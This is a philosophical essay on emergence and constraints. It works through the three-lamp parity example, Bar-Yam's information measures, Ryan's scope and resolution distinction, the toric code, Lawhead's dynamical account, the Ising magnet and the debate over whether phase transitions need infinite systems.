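The gears of a clock also constrain each other's motion, but no gear makes or repairs another. Similarly, the wire constrains the bead but doesn't depend on it. Closure therefore distinguishes organisms from ordinary machines as well as from test tubes, because the constraints in an organism depend on one another for their existence.

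A biologist still has to pick a time scale and decide what counts as one constraint. The boundary of the set can also be unclear, since animals need oxygen from plants, and many plants need animals to pollinate them. But the constraints depend on each other regardless of these choices. If a surgeon stopped the heart and nothing replaced it, for example, the vessels would decay.

In an earlier paper, *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (2013), Mossio, Bich and Moreno argue that parts have causal powers when related that they lack when separate, and that closure is an emergent kind of causal organization. They also argue that this doesn't require the whole organism to act on its own parts, which is sensible because everything in the example happens through one organ affecting another. But as with Yates's water molecule, the new powers are just those of the parts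 in that arrangement.

### Whether constraints are causes

Winning argues that constraints are more basic than the causal powers of particular objects. One example is a chaperone, a molecule that folds a protein and then returns to its original shape. A biologist can describe the chaperone and the protein as two objects with shapes, or as many atoms with bonds between them. Powers belong to objects, so which things have powers depends on the description. But the constraints, meaning the limits on how the molecules can move, are the same in both descriptions. Winning says that these constraints ground the powers, and he doesn't think that anything further, such as a law outside the objects, explains the constraints.

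This is a reasonable way to avoid treating a constraint as one more object that pushes things. But it is hard to see why the constraint on the bead should be basic, since the forces between the atoms of the wire and the bead explain it. Winning could reply that those forces are constraints too, but then "constraint" covers everything that limits how anything can change, and the term no longer distinguishes what the wire does from what a gust of wind does.

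Winning and the philosopher William Bechtel have also used constraints to explain control in organisms. An enzyme constrains a reaction, and a cell can often switch the enzyme on or off by attaching a small chemical group to it. The cell then controls the reaction by altering a constraint on it. It is natural to call the enzyme a cause in such cases, because changing it changes the reaction.

The philosopher Lauren Ross argues in *The Explanatory Nature of Constraints* (2023) that some constraints are causal, while others come from laws of nature or from mathematics. No spacecraft can travel faster than light, and nobody can divide seven coins into two equal piles, and no one could intervene to change either limit. The wire that guides a bead is a causal constraint because someone can bend it and so change the bead's path.

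Still, the wire is different from the restriction it imposes. The wire is an object that exerts forces, so it is a cause on almost any theory of causation. The restriction is the fact that the bead can only be on the circle. If someone counted that fact as an additional cause, Kim's exclusion argument would apply to it, because the restriction adds no push to the one the bead gets from the wire's atoms. But the restriction can still explain something that a complete list of the forces in one run does not. The list explains why the bead took the path it did in that run, and the restriction, though it exerts no force, explains why the bead would have stayed on the circle wherever it had started.

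## A constraint on the whole that no part reveals

Anyone who watches the bead on its wire for long enough will see that it never leaves the circle. Other constraints appear only in the system as a whole, and watching any part of it, for however long, won't reveal them. One example is Bar-Yam's string with a parity bit, which can be worked through with just three bits.

### An odd number of lamps

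Suppose three lamps A, B and C can each be on (1) or off (0), and the number of lit lamps must be odd. Four of the eight arrangements obey the rule:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If these four states are equally likely, each lamp is on half the time, and any two lamps show each of the combinations 11, 10, 01 and 00 a quarter of the time. Three independent lamps, each on half the time, would give the same figures, so someone who recorded only one or two of the lamps could not detect the rule, even after years. Yet the states of any two lamps determine the third. For example, C is on only when A and B match.

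The rule "exactly one lamp is on" also applies to all three lamps, but it allows only 100, 010 and 001, so someone watching just A and B would soon notice that they are never on together. A global constraint applies to the whole system but cannot be detected in the statistics of any smaller set of its parts. The parity rule fits this definition, unlike "exactly one", and it still does in longer rows. If a thousand lamps must have an odd number lit, any 999 of them look completely random, which is also why researchers use parity as a hard test for neural networks.

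### Counting the information

Entropy measures how much information it takes, on average, to specify a system's state. Three independent lamps would have an entropy of 3 bits, but the parity rule leaves four equally likely states, which reduces the entropy to 2 bits. Such a reduction usually shows up as mutual information between two parts, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For A and B this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the other pairs share no information either.

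Bar-Yam describes such cases with a quantity he calls variety. He first works out D(k), the information that exactly k parts share:

- D(1) = 0, because nothing about a lamp remains uncertain once someone knows the other two.
- D(2) = 3, because once someone knows one lamp, the other two share one bit, and there are three pairs.
- D(3) = −1, because the three amounts must add up to the total of 2 bits.

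D(3) also follows directly from the entropies H of the lamps and their combinations:

H(A) + H(B) + H(C) − H(AB) − H(AC) − H(BC) + H(ABC) = 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −1

The variety V(k) is the information at scale k or larger, so V(1) = 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, V(2) = 3 − 1 = 2 and V(3) = −1. Other rules for three lamps give different results:

| Rule | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, lamps independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
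| All three always match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd number on | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Exactly one on | 1.58 | 1.58 | −0.42 |

The −1 corrects an overcount and doesn't mean that the lamps contain negative information. Two lamps share a bit only when the state of the third is known. Adding up the shared bits for all three pairs gives 3 bits, but the system has only 2.

Bar-Yam argues that the negative values are not a flaw in the mathematics, because the constraint on the whole affects every subset. That seems right, but a negative value isn't a reliable sign of a global constraint. Requiring exactly one bit to be on also produces a negative value, although the effect of that constraint is visible in pairs of bits. The sign of the last term also depends on the number of bits. When an odd number of bits must be on, four bits give varieties of 3, 3, −3 and 1, while ten bits give values that range from −126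 to 126.

Most real constraints are probably easier to detect from a few parts than parity is. One of Bar-Yam's examples is an organization with a fixed total budget, where one group can gain only if another loses. Suppose four people each gain or lose one unit and the changes must cancel. Any given pair moves in opposite directions in four of the six possible outcomes. If those outcomes are equally likely, someone who followed just two people would see opposite changes two-thirds of the time, instead of half the time without the constraint. Bar-Yam acknowledges that a budget also constrains smaller groups.

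### Watching a lamp and trying to flip it

Bar-Yam distinguishes four types of emergence. Type 0 is the difference between a whole and its parts in isolation. For example, a list of the atoms in an object leaves out their arrangement. Type 1, which he calls weak emergence, relates a detailed description of the whole to a coarser one, such as a photograph to a version with fewer pixels. Type 2 comes from a global constraint on an ensemble. Type 3 depends on the system's surroundings, as a key's ability to open a door depends on the lock. He calls types 2 and 3 strong emergence.

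Parity belongs to type 2, since a single arrangement such as 100 looks the same whether or not there is a rule.

Someone who only watches lamp A sees nothing unusual, but someone who tries to change it may discover the constraint. Flipping one lamp would make the number of lit lamps even, which the rule forbids, but flipping two at once keeps it odd. Someone who knew only about lamp A would find that their attempts to flip it sometimes worked and sometimes failed, depending on whether somebody else was flipping another lamp at the same moment. Bar-Yam concludes that we sometimes have to understand the whole before we can understand a part.

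This assumes that something enforces the rule, but in a computer nothing has to. If electrical noise flips one bit in a stored string, the number of ones becomes even, and the computer detects the error. The parity bit is useful because the string doesn't resist the change. Before the error, though, such strings can have exactly the same ensemble as lamps that do resist. Bar-Yam describes both cases, but the ensemble alone doesn't distinguish them. To know how a system responds to flips, we also need to know which transitions it can make, which is why Lawhead's use of the parity example concerns a system's dynamics.

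### A logic gate can do it

Bar-Yam's definition of strong emergence excludes anything found in the interactions between the parts, but an ordinary electronic component can produce the parity ensemble. Suppose coin tosses set lamps A and B, and both are wired to a logic gate that turns C on if A and B match and off if they differ. The four allowed states then occur equally often. Bar-Yam describes much the same construction, in which two bits take any values and the last one has to satisfy the rule. Signals travel along the wires and transistors respond to the voltages that reach them, so the whole doesn't act on anything here.

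Pairwise interactions can also produce the parity rule. This matters because Bar-Yam takes ordinary physical interactions to be pairwise, and could reply that the gate relates three lamps at once. Suppose instead that a dial has four positions, one for each allowed state, and is connected separately to each lamp. Each interaction is between the dial and one lamp, and the lamps don't interact with each other. If the dial turns to random positions, the lamps still obey the rule.

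So whether the interactions include the constraint depends on what we count as a part and as an interaction. Bar-Yam could count the dial as part of the environment, which he says causes such a constraint by selecting the allowed states. That is a fair description, but the constraint then has an ordinary cause outside the lamps. This does not support his further claim that strong emergence involves causation from the global to the local.

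The gate makes that claim look even less likely. Flipping A changes C, but forcing C to change by holding the gate's output at the wrong voltage leaves A and B as they were. The three lamps have the same role in the ensemble, even though the causal influence runs only from A and B to C. We therefore can't infer from the ensemble that the whole influences each lamp.

The parity rule adds no new powers or laws, so it is not strong emergence in the usual sense. But Bar-Yam is right on the narrower point that the statistics of every smaller set of lamps leave out a fact about all three, whichever mechanism produces it.

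### Whether the probabilities express ignorance

At any moment the lamps are in one definite state, such as 100. An unlimited observer would know that state, assign it a probability of one, and calculate an entropy of zero. If the probabilities in the ensemble only reflect somebody's uncertainty, the information that seems to be missing from the pairs is missing only for that person, and the emergence is epistemic.

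Bar-Yam answers that a single microstate isn't physically meaningful, because physics studies reproducible experiments, and preparing a system the same way many times gives many different microstates. That seems too strong, since three lamps are in some state even if nobody can repeat the experiment. But the point about repetition suggests a better answer, which is to treat the probabilities as frequencies. If the dial turns a million times, the lamps will show 100 on about a quarter of the turns. The unlimited observer would count the same number and agree that any two lamps look independent.

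We can also describe the constraint without probabilities, using only the set of allowed states. Each lamp can be on or off, and each pair can show all four combinations, but the three lamps together can show only four of the eight arrangements. This description doesn't refer to anyone's uncertainty, and it holds even when the states are not equally likely. Suppose the dial is biased so that 111 comes up 70% of the time and each other allowed state 10%. Each lamp is then on 80% of the time. If the lamps were independent, A and B would both be on 64% of the time, but they are both on 70% of the time. Every combination of A and B can still occur, so a list of the combinations each pair can show still doesn't reveal the rule.

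The bare set avoids the worry about ignorance only if "allowed" means that the mechanism could produce the state, which makes the set a fact about the mechanism. If "allowed" means that the state might be the actual one for all somebody knows, the set is epistemic. Even on the first meaning, someone could cut a wire and make 110 possible, so we have to say what we are holding fixed, such as that the wires stay intact. But this is a choice about what to describe, like the choice of a coarse-graining.

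### How hard the rule is to describe

*A constructive approach to the epistemological problem of emergence in complex systems* (Pascual-García, 2018) analyzes three systems, each with three bits and four allowed states. In one, the first bit is always on. In another, a bit can be on only if the next bit is on too, which leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111. The third is the parity example.

We can describe each system by listing the combinations that never occur. Fixing the first bit takes one statement, however many bits there are. The rule about neighbors takes N − 1 statements for N bits, one for each neighboring pair. Parity requires listing every forbidden state separately, which takes 2ᴺ⁻¹ statements. With 20 bits, the three lists contain 1, 19 and 524,288 statements. Pascual-García conjectures that no global constraint can be described compactly by joining statements about single bits with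 "and" and "or".

This difficulty comes more from the language than from the rule. Anyone allowed to use the word "odd" can state the parity rule in one line. Even without that word, the conjecture seems wrong if the statements can be nested. An odd number of eight bits are on if an odd number of the first four are on and an even number of the last four, or the other way round. Splitting each group of four in the same way, and then each pair, gives a description that mentions single bits 64 times, while listing all 128 allowed states would mention them 1,024 times. Earlier, Pascual-García (2016), in *A topological approach to the problem of emergence in complex systems*, had also compared short computer programs that generate the three systems, and found the one for parity only slightly more complex.

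Pascual-García also proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the language. Forget one bit, put it back with no restriction, and count how many states are now possible. The coverage excess is

(states after putting the bit back − states originally allowed) / (all possible states − states originally allowed)

In the system where the first bit is always on, forgetting that bit allows all eight states, which gives (8 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 1. Forgetting either of the other bits gives 0, so the average is 1/3. The rule about neighbors gives (6 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 1/2 for each bit. Parity gives 1 for each, because forgetting any one bit removes the constraint entirely. Pascual-García defines emergence strength as −log(1 − average coverage excess), which is about 0.41, 0.69 and infinity for the three systems, and calls an infinite value strong emergence.

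Emergence strength can be infinite even when the whole only weakly constrains the parts. Suppose a rule forbids only 110 and allows the other seven states. Every pair of bits can still show all four combinations, so forgetting any bit loses the rule completely. The coverage excess is (8 − 7)/(8 − 7) = 1, and the emergence strength is again infinite, although the rule excludes only one of eight states. The measure detects whether smaller sets of bits reveal anything about what is impossible, without reference to anyone's knowledge.

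### Scope and resolution

Many writers explain emergence in terms of levels, such as the level of cells and the level of organisms. Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, thinks this conflates the scope of a description, which is the set of parts it covers, with its resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes their states. A satellite picture of a city has a wide scope and a coarse resolution, while a photograph of one brick has a narrow scope and a fine resolution. Someone who moves from one to the other changes both, and can easily mistake an effect of scope for an effect of level.

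Ryan argues that making a description coarser never adds a property, because an observer who has the fine description can coarse-grain it and find the same property. He calls such a property weakly emergent and attributes it to a limitation of the observer. Widening the scope, however, can reveal a property that was missing from every smaller set of parts at the same resolution. Ryan calls this a novel emergent property and considers it at least partly a feature of the world. The lamps fit his account well, since someone who already sees A and B clearly can't learn the parity rule by looking at them more closely and has to look at C as well.

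One of Ryan's examples is a Möbius strip, which has only one side. If the strip is made from a single row of triangles, joined at the ends with a half twist, removing any triangle leaves an ordinary strip with two sides.

Another is secret sharing, a method for dividing a secret among several people so that too small a group learns nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 3, and every result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 7. The owner picks a random number, say 2, and adds it to the secret once for the first person, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 5, 0 and 2. Someone who has only the 5 can't rule out any secret from 0 to 6, because each fits some choice of random number. But the first two people can subtract 5 from 0 to get −5, which leaves the same remainder as 2, so the random number was 2 and the secret is 5 − 2 = 3. Unlimited computing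 power wouldn't help someone with one share, because a single share, unlike a starting pattern in the Game of Life, doesn't determine the answer.

Ryan is right to separate scope from resolution, but goes too far in calling every coarse property a limitation of the observer. A row of coins can have two heads no matter how clearly someone sees each coin.

Ryan also has trouble excluding trivial cases. No smaller set of bricks has the weight of the whole wall, yet he doesn't want to call the weight emergent, because a sum is the same however the parts are arranged. But whether the number of lit lamps is odd doesn't depend on how they are arranged either. A better reason is that we learn something about the wall's weight by weighing some of the bricks, since the wall must weigh at least as much. If we toss three fair coins and look at only two, we learn nothing about whether the total number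 of heads is odd.

The idea of scope also simplifies Bar-Yam's type 3. Ryan says that opening the door is a property of the key and the lock together, and that people create a puzzle by attributing it to the key alone. As with the dial, the choice of parts still matters, and Ryan accepts that someone who divides a system into the wrong parts may attribute a property to a wider scope than necessary.

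### Loops that cross a boundary

Physicists have found similar constraints in quantum systems. The simplest model is Alexei Kitaev's toric code, which places quantum bits (qubits) on the edges of a grid. Levin and Wen's *Detecting topological order in a ground state wave function* describes a version on a honeycomb grid, where each edge either carries a piece of string or is empty. In the ground state, which has the lowest energy, the strings form closed loops. Three edges meet at each corner, and either none or two of them carry string, so each corner is a copy of the parity example with an even number in place of an odd one. The ground state is a quantum superposition that combines every pattern of closed loops equally.

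If we draw a closed curve around a region of the grid, strings must cross it an even number of times, because a loop that enters the region must also leave it. This follows from the rules at the corners. If we add up the strings at every corner inside the region, the total is even. Each string on an edge wholly inside is counted twice, so the number of strings on edges that cross the curve must also be even. If *n* edges cross the curve, any *n* − 1 of them can show any pattern, and that pattern determines whether the last edge has a string. There are therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible patterns instead of 2ⁿ, so the region has an entropy of *n* − 1 bits.

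This entropy measures entanglement, the quantum connection between the region and everything outside it. Kitaev and Preskill, in *Topological entanglement entropy*, independently obtained a more general result. For a large disk with a boundary of length *L*, the entropy is

*S* = α*L* − γ

plus terms that vanish as the disk grows. The number α depends on the details of the material, but γ doesn't change when someone slightly alters the interactions or the shape of the disk. For the toric code, γ is log 2, which is the one missing bit. To separate it from the much larger boundary term, Kitaev and Preskill divide the disk into three regions A, B and C and calculate

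*S*(A) + *S*(B) + *S*(C) − *S*(AB) − *S*(BC) − *S*(AC) + *S*(ABC)

The boundary terms cancel and leave −γ. The same combination gave −1 for the three lamps, and it gives −1 bit here too.

Small parts of the grid reveal as little as small groups of lamps do. *Ground state entanglement and geometric entropy in the Kitaev's model* includes a proof that no two qubits in the toric code are entangled with each other, although the two parts are entangled however the grid is divided in two. The worry about ignorance is also weaker here, because the grid as a whole is in one definite quantum state with zero entropy, and an observer who knows that state exactly will still calculate *n* − 1 bits of entropy for the region.

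The toric code's energy is a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighboring qubits, yet the constraint they produce can cover a boundary of any length. By Bar-Yam's definition, the toric code would therefore be strongly emergent only if these terms didn't count as interactions between the parts.

In *Realizing topologically ordered states on a quantum processor* (2021), Satzinger, Liu and colleagues prepared the ground state on 31 superconducting qubits using one- and two-qubit gates. They measured the entropies of many small regions and used Kitaev and Preskill's formula to combine them. Regions of four, six and nine qubits gave average values of −0.89, −0.90 and −0.95 bits. The ideal value is −1, and a state without this kind of order would give 0. In *Topological Order from Measurements and Feed-Forward on a Trapped Ion Quantum Computer* (2023), Iqbal, Tantivasadakarn and colleagues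 used a grid of 16 trapped ions and found missing entropies of 0.93 ± 0.055 bits for four qubits and 1.05 ± 0.093 for six.

These results are good evidence that the states have the predicted constraint. But both groups built the states gate by gate, so they didn't show that a material would settle into such a state on its own. The regions were also small. *Probing topological entanglement on large scales* (2024) proposes a way to test larger ones, with separate measurements to distinguish quantum entanglement from a classical form of topological entropy. *Simulating Topological Order on Quantum Processors* (Gammon-Smith, Knap and Pollmann, 2025) describes the fractional quantum Hall effect, which physicists observe in electrons confined to a plane, as the first experimental realization of this kind of order, but says that producing and verifying such order is still an outstanding challenge.

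Iqbal and colleagues' grid also has a feature that the local rules don't determine. They connected its opposite edges, giving it the topology of a doughnut's surface. The grid therefore has four ground states, all of which obey every local rule. The states differ in whether an odd or even number of strings crosses a line all the way around the doughnut, in each of two directions. No measurement on a patch that doesn't reach all the way around can distinguish them. The team aimed for the state that is even in both directions, and its measurements averaged 0.916 and 0.914 on a scale where 1 means always even and −1 always odd. Which of the four states the grid is in depends on how someone prepared it, and the complete quantum state of the qubits determines which one it is, so even this feature is only weakly emergent.

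## Emergence as a constraint on a system's dynamics

The parity rule limits which states three lamps can be in, but not how they move between those states. Lawhead uses the example as a model for brains, ant colonies and other systems that change over time, and argues that an emergent feature is a constraint on how such a system can change.

He is trying to avoid two other views, and he thinks neither fits what scientists mean when they call behavior emergent. The first, which he attributes to Kim, is that tickles and pains are just shorthand for relations among simpler things, so scientists ought to study the simpler things. The second is that emergent features are non-physical and science can't study them.

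### Lawhead's argument

Lawhead doesn't set out his argument in premises, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A pattern in how a system changes is a restriction on how it can change.
2. We can describe one system in several state spaces, and it may show patterns in each of them.
3. Choosing a state space is only choosing a description, so a restriction we find under one description holds of the system under all of them.
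4. When a new feature appears, it can therefore change the system's dynamical form, the pattern of transitions that its states follow, under several very different descriptions at once.
5. A feature is emergent if its appearance does this to a significant degree.

The first step is nearly true by definition. If hot coffee left in a kitchen always cools, then the kitchen can't pass from a state with hot coffee to one with hotter coffee unless someone heats it. But some patterns are accidental, such as a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row when nothing stopped it from landing tails. The argument requires patterns that would also have held from other starting points, as the rule for gliders would.

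The third step holds in one direction but not always in the other. Suppose a coarse-graining *f* assigns each microstate *x* to a macrostate *f*(*x*). If the system can't enter the macrostate M, it can't enter any microstate with *f*(*x*) = M, so every coarse restriction is also a fine one. But if the system can't enter one particular microstate, it may still reach the same macrostate through another. For example, if the number of lit lamps must be odd, someone who counts them will never get zero or two, but someone who looks only at the first lamp will see it both on and off, as if there were no rule.

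Lawhead illustrates this difficulty with a pencil stuck through three sheets of paper. Each sheet stands for a state space and has a shape cut out of it. The pencil can move only where all three holes overlap, so a narrow slot in one sheet can make the shapes of the other holes almost irrelevant. He concludes that a new constraint always applies to the system but may not make a difference under every description. The analogy is slightly misleading because someone can cut each sheet separately, whereas forbidding a count of two also forbids 110, 101 and 011.

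That link between descriptions is supervenience. If people's thoughts could vary independently of their neurons, restricting their thoughts would not restrict their neurons, and the third step would fail. Lawhead's account therefore relies on supervenience and describes a kind of weak emergence, although he introduces strong emergence as a failure of supervenience. He treats the account as compatible with the spirit of reductive physicalism, and leaves open how emergent constraints relate to the fundamental laws.

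### Why the whole seems to push the parts

Lawhead thinks emergent constraints reflect more than ignorance, because no amount of information about the bits individually or in pairs would reveal the parity rule. He also thinks they are not mysterious, because a constraint is only a fact about which states and transitions are possible for the system.

This also lets Lawhead explain why people believe in downward causation. He says that while someone is awake and conscious, their neurons can't all fire in rapid succession in order of position, from the top of the head down. On his account, being awake is a pattern in the brain's activity, and this sequence doesn't fit the pattern. A scientist who looked only at individual neurons would miss that reason. They might find nothing to prevent the sequence, yet never observe it, and wrongly conclude that consciousness blocks it by acting on the neurons.

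The explanation is sensible, but the example is close to a tautology, because neurons that keep to a pattern can't also depart from it. The example doesn't explain why they keep to it. His better examples concern habits. People find it hard to pat their head while rubbing their belly because practice has strengthened some connections between neurons, which makes some sequences of firing easy to start and others hard. The strength of these connections explains why the pattern persists, and it is an ordinary fact about the parts.

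### Boundary conditions, order and organization

To separate emergent constraints from boundary conditions, Lawhead imagines the three bits as part of a much larger set, where a boundary condition might confine all activity to those three. He then asks how likely a random flip of one of the three is to produce a permitted state. The boundary condition permits every such flip, while the parity constraint permits none, because a single flip always makes the number of lit bits even.

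This test distinguishes the two restrictions in Lawhead's example, but other boundary conditions don't fit the contrast. Suppose four lamps are wired so that an even number must be on, and somebody outside the system holds the fourth lamp on. An odd number of the other three must then be on. If the person holds the fourth lamp off instead, an even number of the three must be on. So a condition at the edge of the system, together with the wiring, produces the kind of constraint that he contrasts with boundary conditions. We can count the fourth lamp as part of the system or part of its boundary, and the limits on the other three are the same either way.

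Lawhead also distinguishes order from organization, which many writers treat as the same thing. Order is a property of a system's state, while organization is a property of its dynamics. A system is highly ordered if it has low entropy, meaning that its macrostate contains relatively few microstates. It becomes more organized as more patterns, at several levels of description, come to govern how it changes, and as the range of states it can reach shrinks. Cold, uniform hydrogen gas can be very ordered with hardly any organization. An ant colony that a backhoe has just dug up is disordered but still organized, because the ants keep their different roles and will respond to the damage in different ways.

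Crystals are his main example of order without organization. Their atoms form a regular lattice, and whatever happens to a crystal, within limits, it will "just sit there" and perhaps vibrate a little. He defines organization as the process by which emergent constraints come to exist. A system is self-organized if some of those constraints result from feedback within it. An exact copy of an adult's brain, assembled atom by atom in a laboratory, would be as organized as the original but not self-organized, because it would have had almost no influence on the machines that built it.

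### Flipping two lamps at a time

To give the parity example dynamics, suppose that at each step a mechanism picks two of the three lamps at random and flips both. From 100, the lamps can go to 010, 001 or 111. Each of these four odd states can lead to any of the other three, so over time the lamps spend a quarter of their steps in each. They never reach an even state. Flipping two lit lamps lowers the number lit by two, flipping two dark ones raises it by two, and flipping one of each leaves it the same, so whether the number is odd or even never changes.

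The constraint can be derived in three lines from the rule for the lamps and the starting state. If the system started at 000, it would stay in the four even states, and if the mechanism flipped one lamp at a time, it would reach all eight. This conflicts with Lawhead's description of the forbidden states as ones the system can't enter wherever it starts and whatever its dynamics.

He also writes that the constraint is "not reducible to a constraint on individual bits" and doesn't result from pairs of bits influencing each other. The first claim is right. Someone who watched only lamps A and B would see A change alone, B change alone or both change, each a third of the time. They would see the same if a coin toss set C at every step and there were no constraint on the three lamps together. So the rule can't be detected from how any two lamps change or how often they are on.

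That doesn't make the constraint irreducible in Broad's sense, since anyone who knows the mechanism can deduce it. It isn't emergent in Bedau's sense either, because the deduction requires no simulation. Lawhead can still claim that the constraint is a fact about the three lamps together that doesn't appear in any smaller set of them, and an unlimited observer would agree.

His definition of emergence is harder to apply because it concerns what happens when a feature appears, and in this system the parity is fixed from the first step. We could compare this system with one that flips one lamp at a time, and say that changing to pairs introduces the constraint. That change restricts both which arrangements the system can reach and how many lamps can be lit, since the count can then be only one or three. It is hard to say whether arrangements and counts are two "disparate levels".

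### A magnet below its critical temperature

A magnet is a better test because its constraint really does appear. Physicists often study magnets with the Ising model, in which each site of a grid has a spin that points up or down. Neighboring spins have lower energy when they match. The energy is

*H* = −*J* Σ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

where *s* is +1 for up and −1 for down, *J* is a positive constant, and the sum covers every pair of neighbors. Turning every spin over leaves the energy unchanged, so nothing in the rule favors up or down.

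At high temperatures, heat keeps flipping the spins, so about half point each way and the average spin, called the magnetization, stays near zero. Below a critical temperature, most of the spins align. On a square grid, the critical temperature is about 2.27 *J*/*k*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1.5 *J*/*k*, the model's exact solution implies that about 99.3% of the spins in a large grid point the same way.

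A square grid with *L* spins on each side, flipping a few spins at a time, can get from mostly up to mostly down only by passing through states in which an up region meets a down region along a line that crosses the grid. Each mismatched pair on that line adds 2*J* of energy, so a straight line adds about 2*JL*. Heat very rarely supplies that much energy by chance, and the waiting time grows exponentially with *L*. If it grew as *e*ᴸ, for example, going from 20 spins on a side to 40 would multiply the wait by about 485 million. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems* (Fraser 2016) points out that a magnet with as many atoms as a real one might not reverse on its own within the age of the universe.

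Physicists expect three kinds of behavior as the grid grows. Above the critical temperature, the time the magnet takes to settle down hardly depends on its size. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the grid's side length. At the critical temperature, the time should grow only as a power of the side length. Lubetzky and Sly (2010) proved this for the square grid in *Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time*.

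So below the critical temperature, the direction of magnetization confines the magnet to half of its state space, though individual spins keep flipping back and forth. *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations* (2021) contains a proof of how fast the system changes within each half. If a coin toss decides whether a square grid starts with every spin up or every spin down, the grid reaches equilibrium in a time roughly proportional to the number of spins. The coin toss randomizes the direction of magnetization, which the spins would take exponentially long to do by themselves.

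Unlike parity, this constraint can be detected by observing only a few parts. Someone who followed a single spin would soon notice that it usually pointed up. Even across many magnets, half of them magnetized each way, two distant spins in the same magnet would match about 98.7% of the time at the temperature given above.

The magnet fits Lawhead's definition quite well. When it cools, individual spins start to favor one direction, the magnetization stops fluctuating around zero, and the magnet starts to attract nails. The constraint also depends on the magnet's history, as he says emergent constraints do, since two magnets at the same temperature can point in opposite directions. But like the parity of the lamps, the constraint follows from a rule about neighboring parts and from how the system started.

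### "More is different"

The physicist Philip Anderson uses examples like this in *More Is Different* (1972), the best-known defense of emergence by a scientist. He accepts reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejects the "constructionist" hypothesis that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He thinks new laws and concepts appear at each level of complexity, and that finding them takes as much creativity as particle physics does.

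His examples are molecules of increasing size. A molecule of ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. Nitrogen is slightly negative and hydrogen slightly positive, so a fixed pyramid would have a dipole moment. But the nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunneling, which inverts the pyramid about 30 billion times a second. Only an equal mixture of the two pyramids stays the same over time, and that mixture has no dipole moment. Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, although in theory it must eventually invert. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do. In some crystals, the chance of the whole dipole reversing by itself is negligible even over the age of the universe.

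Physicists call this broken symmetry, because the laws treat both orientations alike but the object has only one of them. Anderson's series is useful for the constraint account because the same kind of restriction gets stronger with size. An ammonia molecule keeps its orientation for about 30 trillionths of a second, while a crystal keeps its orientation for longer than anyone could observe. A tendency doesn't become a constraint at any particular size. We have to choose how long a restriction must last to count as a constraint, but whether a molecule's restriction lasts that long is a fact about the molecule.

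Anderson makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people can't, in practice, derive the behavior of large systems from the laws that govern their parts. His evidence is that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. This is epistemic emergence, since an unlimited observer could have explained it immediately. The second claim, which would hold even for an unlimited observer, is that large systems settle into states with less symmetry than their laws, and that this makes solids rigid. The atoms in a crystal have lower energy when they keep fixed positions relative to each other, so pushing one end of a ruler moves the other end too.

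McKenzie (2025), in a review in the same tradition, treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence, meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack. He notes that nobody has established whether irreducibility, unpredictability or discontinuities are necessary or sufficient for it.

### Whether phase transitions need infinite systems

Anderson also wrote that the change to a broken symmetry is mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. This has led to a long dispute, because real magnets are finite.

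Physicists calculate a magnet's properties from its partition function *Z*, which for *N* spins is a sum of 2ᴺ terms, one for each arrangement:

*Z* = Σ *e*^(−*H*/*kT*)

The free energy is −*kT* ln *Z*, and its derivatives give the magnetization and other quantities. Thermodynamics represents a phase transition as a point where the free energy or one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. But for a finite magnet, *Z* is a finite sum of exponentials, so both *Z* and its logarithm are smooth. By the thermodynamic definition, then, no finite magnet or kettle of water undergoes a phase transition.

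The philosopher Craig Callender concluded that we shouldn't take the thermodynamic definition of a phase transition so seriously. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, instead defends what he calls the "manifestly outlandish" proposal that we need infinite systems to understand finite ones. He argues that the difference between a magnet's phases is a physical discontinuity, like a drop breaking off a faucet, and that a mathematical singularity is the right way to represent it. Statistical mechanics yields the singularity only for infinite systems, so he thinks thermodynamics doesn't reduce to the statistical mechanics of finite ones.

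In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) defines emergence as behavior that is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, and reduction as deduction. He argues that a phase transition can be both emergent and reducible. Physicists can deduce the sharp jump by taking the limit of infinite system size, and a weaker version of the same behavior already occurs in finite systems.

A simple calculation shows what he means. A single spin in a magnetic field has an average value of tanh *h*, where *h* measures the strength of the field relative to the temperature. If *N* spins could only flip together, the average would be tanh(*Nh*). In a weak field with *h* = 0.001, the average is 0.001 for one spin, about 0.76 for a thousand, and almost exactly 1 for a million. The curve is smooth for every finite *N*, but its slope at zero field is *N*, which for a real magnet is so large that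 no instrument could distinguish the curve from a jump.

Butterfield seems to me clearly right about what is physically real. The curve is continuous for every finite *N* and discontinuous in the infinite case. This makes the limit look mysterious if we consider only continuity, but not if we consider how close the finite-*N* curves are to the infinite one. He also quotes later work in which Batterman admits he wrote "rather sloppily" of genuine physical singularities and says it is better to think of a real qualitative change at some scale. Wayne makes a similar objection in *Emergence and singular limits* (2012), using a model of an oscillator to show that a complete lower-level explanation can exist even where the limit is singular.

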